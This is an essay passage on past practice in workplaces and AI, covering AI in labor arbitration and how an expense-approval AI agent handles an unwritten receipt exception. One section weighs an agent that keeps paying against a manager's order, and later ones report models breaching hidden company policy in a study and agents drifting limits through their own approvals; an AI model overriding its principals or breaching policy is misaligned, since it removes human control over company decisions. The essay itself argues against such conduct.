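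The survey is two years old, a long time for AI, and many respondents admitted knowing little about the technology. Their doubts about its accuracy may fade as they become familiar with current models, but some of their other objections could remain. One arbitrator wrote that "parties hire me for my own thought process", and another that AI was "not what the parties bargained for". These objections are about consent, and an employer and union could answer them by agreeing to use AI.

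The Academy took much the same position in Opinion No. 28, issued on March 28, 2026. Arbitrators must tell the parties if they plan to use generative AI for substantive work, such as summarizing evidence, doing research or drafting an award. They must protect confidential material and check the output for errors and omissions. The opinion supports its warnings about accuracy by citing a study in which legal research tools gave false answers 17 to 33 percent of the time, but those tools are now well out of date.

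An arbitrator may not delegate any part of the decision without both parties' consent, regardless of the delegate's error rate. The opinion repeats an earlier warning that "decision making starts with fact finding". Deciding which facts are true and which are important is part of the arbitrator's job, so asking an AI whether supervisors had consistently let the crew leave early, or whether the union knew, would require consent from both sides.

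The boundary is less clear for preparatory work. One part of the opinion requires disclosure when AI summarizes evidence, but another treats any step that helps the arbitrator formulate a draft as decision making, which requires consent. A summary of 40 Fridays that omitted the two grievances would practically decide the case. In the opinion's example of a permissible use, arbitrators avoid this danger by reviewing and summarizing the record themselves before asking an AI to look for inconsistencies or omissions.

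### The AI Arbitrator

Outside labor relations, the American Arbitration Association launched its AI Arbitrator in November 2025 for construction disputes and has since extended it to other commercial cases. As of December 2026, the association's *AI Arbitrator* describes a service for disputes between two parties that an arbitrator can decide from documents alone. Both parties must opt in. According to the association's *Release Notes* from July 2026, the service handled only claims for money and did not offer binding arbitration in California.

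The parties submit their arguments and evidence, and the AI summarizes them. Each party can correct the summary of its own submissions and comment on the AI's account of the case. The AI then analyzes the key issues and drafts an award. A human arbitrator reviews the analysis, changes the draft as needed, and issues the final award. The parties never see the AI's analysis of the issues or its draft, so they cannot tell how much the arbitrator changed.

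The association has advertised savings of 35 to 45 percent in cost and 20 to 25 percent in time since at least the spring of 2026. But Quinn Emanuel reports that the system had issued no awards as of that March, partly because both sides have to agree to use it.

Courts have begun to hear complaints that arbitrators relied too much on AI. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports that a Canadian decision set aside an award on this ground. It also raises the question of how anyone could detect such reliance in an award with no obvious errors. A similar challenge in California failed in December 2025 because the federal court lacked jurisdiction. The next month, the California Senate approved a bill to bar arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026).

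Most past-practice disputes would not suit the AI Arbitrator in its present form. The Judsen workers sought back pay, but they also wanted the practice restored. Many other cases depend on witnesses. Amy Schmitz, a law professor interviewed by Bloomberg Government, expects more resistance to AI in labor arbitration than elsewhere because workers' rights and livelihoods are at stake.

The association expects to extend the system to employment disputes, which would bring it to workers without unions. The requirement that both sides opt in may protect these workers less than it protects two construction companies, because parties can agree in advance and American employers often make arbitration clauses a condition of the job. A worker who accepted the AI Arbitrator in a hiring packet would have had about as much choice as the German foreman had over his writing clause. Consent given after a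 dispute has begun, when the worker knows what is at stake and can refuse, would be much closer to the way an employer and a union choose an arbitrator.

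## What should an AI do when it finds a practice?

An employer's AI can't rule on a practice as an arbitrator would, but it often has to act before anyone has ruled. Suppose a company's expense policy requires a receipt for any expense above $25. Over three years, finance at its Denver office has paid 30 claims of up to $40 without receipts, and has sent employees back for a receipt only for claims above $40. The company then hands the work to an AI agent, and on the first morning an employee claims $34 for a taxi without a receipt.

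The agent could follow the written rule and report the practice, treat the practice as a default until someone objects, or treat it as binding.

### Three ways to handle a taxi fare

An agent that follows the written rule holds the claim, asks for a receipt, and tells finance what the Denver office has been doing. This works best where the rule is clear and a mistake is easy to reverse, since finance can still pay for the taxi next week. It also keeps the agent from turning a few favors into company policy. The main drawback is that the employee expected the usual treatment and can't go back for a receipt. Like the sudden discipline in Mittenthal's lateness example, the refusal comes without warning. If nobody reads the agent's reports, this approach amounts to strict enforcement.

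An agent that treats the practice as a default pays the $34, notes that it relied on the practice, and tells finance how to stop it. This suits small, frequent payments that are easily visible to anyone who might object. Employees get what they expected, and the company can still change its mind. But this approach counts silence as consent, and people easily ignore routine notices from software, so a manager's silence may only mean that the notices went unread.

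An agent that treats the practice as binding keeps paying even if a finance manager tells it to stop, until the company has given the notice or obtained the agreement needed to end the practice. This is easiest to justify when there is strong evidence that the company made a commitment. For example, the finance director might have written to the Denver staff that they could skip receipts for expenses up to $40 in return for a lower meal allowance. A manager looking for savings could not then use the agent to require receipts again while keeping the allowance low.

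If the expense agent refuses an instruction because of past practice, it puts its own reading of history above the decision of the people responsible for the money. An arbitrator can overrule an employer because the employer and the union gave the arbitrator that power, but nobody gave it to the agent. The agent can take the director's message seriously and still follow instructions. It should warn the manager that stopping may break a commitment, send the question to someone who can decide it, and answer truthfully if employees ask about the practice.

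### How much evidence for which use

Arbitrators require different amounts of proof depending on what a practice is supposed to do, and an agent can use the same approach. If the policy required receipts for "significant expenses", the agent would have to interpret "significant". If finance had used $40 as the threshold for three years, that would be the best evidence available, and the agent could pay for the taxi at once without proof that anyone had agreed to the threshold.

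If the policy didn't mention receipts, the agent could also pay, because no rule would forbid it. But before telling the employee that she is entitled to payment without a receipt, it would need evidence that finance meant to commit to this, because an entitlement would add a term to the policy that nobody wrote.

The actual policy specifies $25, and the practice contradicts it. Clear text is the hardest thing for a practice to overcome, so an agent should refer this case to people.

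Referral sounds expensive for a $34 taxi, but the arithmetic favors it. Let *p* be the probability that finance would approve the practice if the agent asked. Suppose a wrong payment costs the company $34. A wrong refusal costs $50, because the employee loses the fare and spends time arguing, and a question takes up $6 of a manager's time. Then:

expected cost of paying = (1 − *p*) × $34

expected cost of refusing = *p* × $50

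cost of asking = $6

Paying without asking is cheapest only if *p* is above 82 percent, and refusing is cheapest only if *p* is below 12 percent. But an answer about the practice also covers later claims. At Denver's rate of ten claims a year, one question costs 60 cents per claim over the first year, which makes asking cheapest for any *p* between about 1 and 98 percent. So the agent should ask about the practice, not just this taxi fare. Meanwhile, someone in finance with the authority to make exceptions can approve this fare without committing the company to paying the next one.

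When an AI asks a human about a practice, the question has to be specific. *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* objects to instructions such as "complex cases go to a human" because they don't tell the human what to decide, and it recommends naming the missing fact. Here, the missing fact is whether anyone responsible for the expense policy decided to accept claims up to $40 without receipts.

The paper also describes how to find the right question by comparing a case where a rule worked with one where it failed, until a single variable explains the difference. Suppose finance paid for a $38 taxi without a receipt but demanded one for a $32 gift card. The amount can't explain the difference, so the agent should ask whether the practice covers only travel.

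### If finance never knew, staff rely on it, or the policy changes

| Situation | Follow the text and report | Default until someone objects | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | Hold the claim and ask finance | Pay and notify finance | Pay, even if a manager says to stop |
| Finance never knew | Hold the claim and report the error | Don't adopt the default | Pay, which turns an error into an obligation |
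| Staff rely on it | Hold the claim, but recommend payment for past trips | Pay through a notice period if finance objects | Pay until the practice properly ends |
| A new policy ends it | Apply the new rule from its start date | Stop on that date | Stop only if the company could end the practice alone |

If a contractor had set the payment software to demand receipts only above $40, finance might not have known. The 30 payments would look the same in the records, but they would be evidence only of what the software did, and not that finance had accepted it. The Port Huron teachers lost for a similar reason. The company can correct the setting for the future, but it has little excuse to take money back from employees who couldn't have known about the error. An English tribunal would also ask what those employees reasonably understood, so the agent shouldn't close the matter as a software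 bug.

Employees' reliance on a practice usually affects when it can end more than whether it can. Denver employees who have stopped collecting receipts need a warning before the rule is enforced, because they can't produce receipts for last week's trips. If they had accepted a lower meal allowance in exchange for the practice, the company would probably owe them more than a warning. The appraisers in Ramsey County made a similar argument about the overtime pay they had given up.

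A new policy is easy to apply if it says that finance will require receipts above $25 from March 1, including in Denver. That would normally settle the matter in a nonunion American company, but it may not be enough where a union or an employment contract protects Denver's practice. A reissued policy that repeats the $25 limit without mentioning Denver is harder to interpret. Judges have had to infer what such a renewal meant, but an agent can ask whoever reissued the policy.

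The change also has to reach everything in the agent's memory. Kirchdorfer and colleagues describe a company that lowers the permitted mismatch between an invoice and its order from €250 to €100. They want every agent to follow the new limit after a single change to the shared memory. If that memory stored the Denver practice separately from the receipt rule, someone could update the rule and leave the old exception in force.

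### Practices that should not bind anyone

Suppose workers at a plant have tied back the safety guard on a cutting machine for ten years because it slows them down. Their supervisors know and approve, and nobody has ever objected. The practice is clear, consistent, old and mutual, so it meets every test for a binding past practice. But an employer and its workers can't validly agree in writing to break a safety law, so a practice that gets its force from implied agreement can't allow them to break it either.

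Mutual consent also isn't enough when the practice affects someone else's rights. If a government grant pays for some of Denver's travel and requires receipts for expenses above $25, finance and the staff can't waive that condition between themselves.

*The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, is the best-known account of how dangerous departures become ordinary. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, engineers had repeatedly found damaged seals in booster rockets from flights that had returned safely. They judged the risk acceptable, and each judgment became part of the baseline for the next. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. An AI that learned only from those flight records could make the same mistake, because it would treat every safe return as another time people had accepted the damage.

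We can learn little about the risk of rare disasters from a run of good luck. A cutting machine that runs 250 shifts a year could go 300 shifts without an injury and still have a true rate of two or three injuries a year.

Workarounds can also hide the problem that led to them. *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* cites research in which front-line workarounds restored local performance but kept organizations from learning about recurring problems. The guard may be badly designed, and if workers tie it back, nobody has to fix it. So an agent should refuse to copy the practice and promptly report it, along with the workers' reason for it. If a practice is more cautious than the rule, such as checking a lock twice, the agent can usually just follow it.

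An agent may be unable to tell that a practice is forbidden. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, tested five models on 120 office tasks. In half of these, carrying out an ordinary request would break company policy because of a fact the model's tools didn't show. One user asked the agent to share with a new engineer everything in an onboarding folder, where HR had temporarily left a restricted document about pay. The models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, committed the violation in 54 to 59 of the 60 risky cases.

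The researchers hid the facts on purpose, so this isn't the error rate for normal office work. But good judgment can't make up for a missing fact. The researchers built a checker that had the hidden facts and simulated the effects of each action before allowing it. It classified 93 percent of the runs correctly, versus 69 percent for a checker that used only content. The expense agent likewise needs to look up who is paying for a trip before it relies on what Denver usually does.

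### When the record is mostly the agent's own

Suppose finance tells the agent to continue the Denver practice, and the company later puts the agent in charge of expenses at all its offices. Within a year, the agent approves 1,000 more claims between $25 and $40 without receipts. The company now has 1,030 approvals on file, and the agent made 97 percent of them.

The 1,000 new approvals add no evidence of what people at the company accepted, even though anyone who searched that file would find what looked like a firm, companywide custom. Once the agent has its instruction, it will approve these claims whether or not finance still agrees, so its approvals have a likelihood ratio of 1. The agent has also spread a local practice to offices that never had it.

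The limit can also drift. Tian and colleagues found that one correct exception made models more likely to allow an incorrect one. If each yearly update led the agent to accept claims 5 percent above the highest on file, ten updates would raise the limit from $40 to about $65 without anyone choosing that number.

The company can prevent much of this by recording who made each approval and leaving the agent's own approvals out of the evidence. Approvals that people gave after seeing the agent's recommendation should also count for less. To collect new evidence, the company could send one claim in 20 to a person who doesn't see the recommendation. That would produce 50 independent decisions a year, more than finance made in the previous three years.

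### Can an agent's conduct create a practice?

Employees may see those 1,000 payments differently. A Boston employee who has received a dozen of them has been dealing with the company and has no reason to care whether a person or a program approved them. Under the German and English tests, the payments could help to create an obligation even if no manager in Boston ever considered them. A union that had to prove mutual agreement would need to show that someone with authority knew or should have known about the payments. A company that installed the agent and could list its approvals at any time would have trouble claiming ignorance.

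So an agent's conduct can probably create a practice that burdens the employer. It seems less likely to create one that burdens the workers, since the employer's software can't accept anything on their behalf, but their silence might count as acceptance. If an airline used software to score its ramp workers for three years and the union never objected, the airline could argue that the union had accepted the scores.

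Union lawyers are trying to prevent that argument. Bonomo, Pitta and Pitta wrote *Model Contract Language, Job Protection, and Reskilling*, training slides for the machinists' union's airline division. They tell negotiators to get protections in writing "before the technology becomes the practice." Their proposed terms would require the airline to notify the union as soon as it asks for bids, chooses a vendor or decides to test a system. Pilot projects would expire automatically and create no past practice, and any material change in a system's data, thresholds or purpose would require new notice. They also warn that discussing a system with management does not mean consenting to it.

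The slides also reject vague promises of a "human in the loop." A reviewer should have the complete record and the authority to reject the system's output, because someone who only clicks "approve" is "a signature block, not a safeguard." By that standard, the agent's 1,000 approvals wouldn't become human decisions if the company had a clerk click through them.

This is sensible advice given how much arbitrators infer from silence, but a clause saying that pilots create no practice applies to both sides. If the expense agent had paid claims without receipts during a pilot, employees couldn't rely on those payments either. Morgan Lewis' *How AI Will Fundamentally Reshape Work in Labor Relations* (2026), written by a law firm for management, gives employers similar advice about timing, telling them to evaluate whether using AI alters the terms of employment or triggers a duty to bargain.

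### What developers tell their models

AI companies have their own rules about unwritten expectations. OpenAI sets out its rules in the Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, which it revised in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Under the new version, models should also follow relevant social and professional norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

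The section on context in OpenAI's Model Spec comes closest to the problem of past practice. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German trade report, preferences a model infers from context must never override explicit instructions at the same or a higher level. A model shouldn't turn a single request into a standing preference unless the user says so, and it should distinguish what someone said from what it inferred. In one example, an agent pays invoices automatically but asks first if the bank details have changed.

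Under these rules, the expense agent should hold the taxi claim and ask, because the $25 limit is an explicit instruction and the $40 practice is an inference. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that rules out treating a prediction of what someone will decide as a decision they have already made. Finance may be very likely to approve the practice, but it hasn't yet.

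The Spec also ranks instructions by their source. Developers direct an application within limits set by OpenAI, and users direct the work within limits set by the developer. If the company is the developer and the employee is the user, her appeal to three years of practice ranks below the company's written policy. This ranking doesn't allow for mutuality, because the higher-ranked party can always change its instructions without the other's agreement. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues that if OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on their own view of what is good for society, it would be adjudicating morality at a very broad level. That is a good reason for an agent not to enforce a practice against the company that deployed it, but employees will need another way to enforce the practice.

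Mowshowitz notes that context can implicitly override the Spec's guidelines, while users have to override its stronger "user-level" principles explicitly. A company could label its own policies the same way, so that local custom could modify the receipt limit but not the rules on grant money. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases. The invoice example seems open to that criticism, since changed bank details are a familiar sign of fraud.

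Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models emphasizes character more than rules, a contrast Mowshowitz also draws. Under the version published in January 2026, Claude should notice standards that people don't state, for example that a programmer probably wants to keep working in the same language. Claude should also follow a business's unexplained instructions if there is plausibly a legitimate reason for them, as a new employee would. A sensible new employee in Denver would assume the $25 limit had some purpose, notice that finance didn't apply it, and ask someone.

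OpenAI says its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, so a company still has to test how its own agent handles such a claim.

### A finding people can contest

When the agent asks finance about the practice, it should send a short written finding that people can check and correct. For Denver, it might look like this:

| Part | Finding |
|---|---|
| Conduct | Finance paid claims without requiring a receipt |
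| Circumstances | Denver office only; $25.01 to $40; taxis, parking and meals; no grant-funded trips |
| Period | The three years before the agent started; 30 claims, all decided by people |
| Exceptions | None found, but the records don't include requests made by phone |
| Who knew | Two finance clerks; no evidence that the finance director knew |
| Basis of acceptance | Inferred from repeated payment; nothing in writing |
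| Expiry | In 90 days, or sooner if the receipt policy changes |

Each row is a specific claim that people can dispute. A clerk could reply that the director had told them in a meeting to stop chasing small receipts, which would change the rows on who knew and the basis of acceptance. An employee could report that finance had refused her $30 claim over the phone, which would mean the practice was less consistent than it looked.

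Employees and finance therefore both need to see the finding. It should give the number of claims without naming the people who made them, because a list of 30 employees without receipts would look like a disciplinary file. Bonomo and colleagues want workers to have access to the full record about themselves, a chance to respond, and corrections that reach every system that used the mistaken information. If the finding wrongly included Boston, for example, correcting the document would not help until every agent that had read it stopped relying on the mistake.

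Whoever is responsible for the expense policy should answer, since a clerk's approval would only repeat what the records already show. If nobody answers within 90 days, the finding should lapse, because otherwise an unread message could commit the company to the practice. The agent should then give employees notice before applying the $25 limit to new expenses. If the responsible person approves the practice, the company should write it into the policy, including the office, the amount and a review date.
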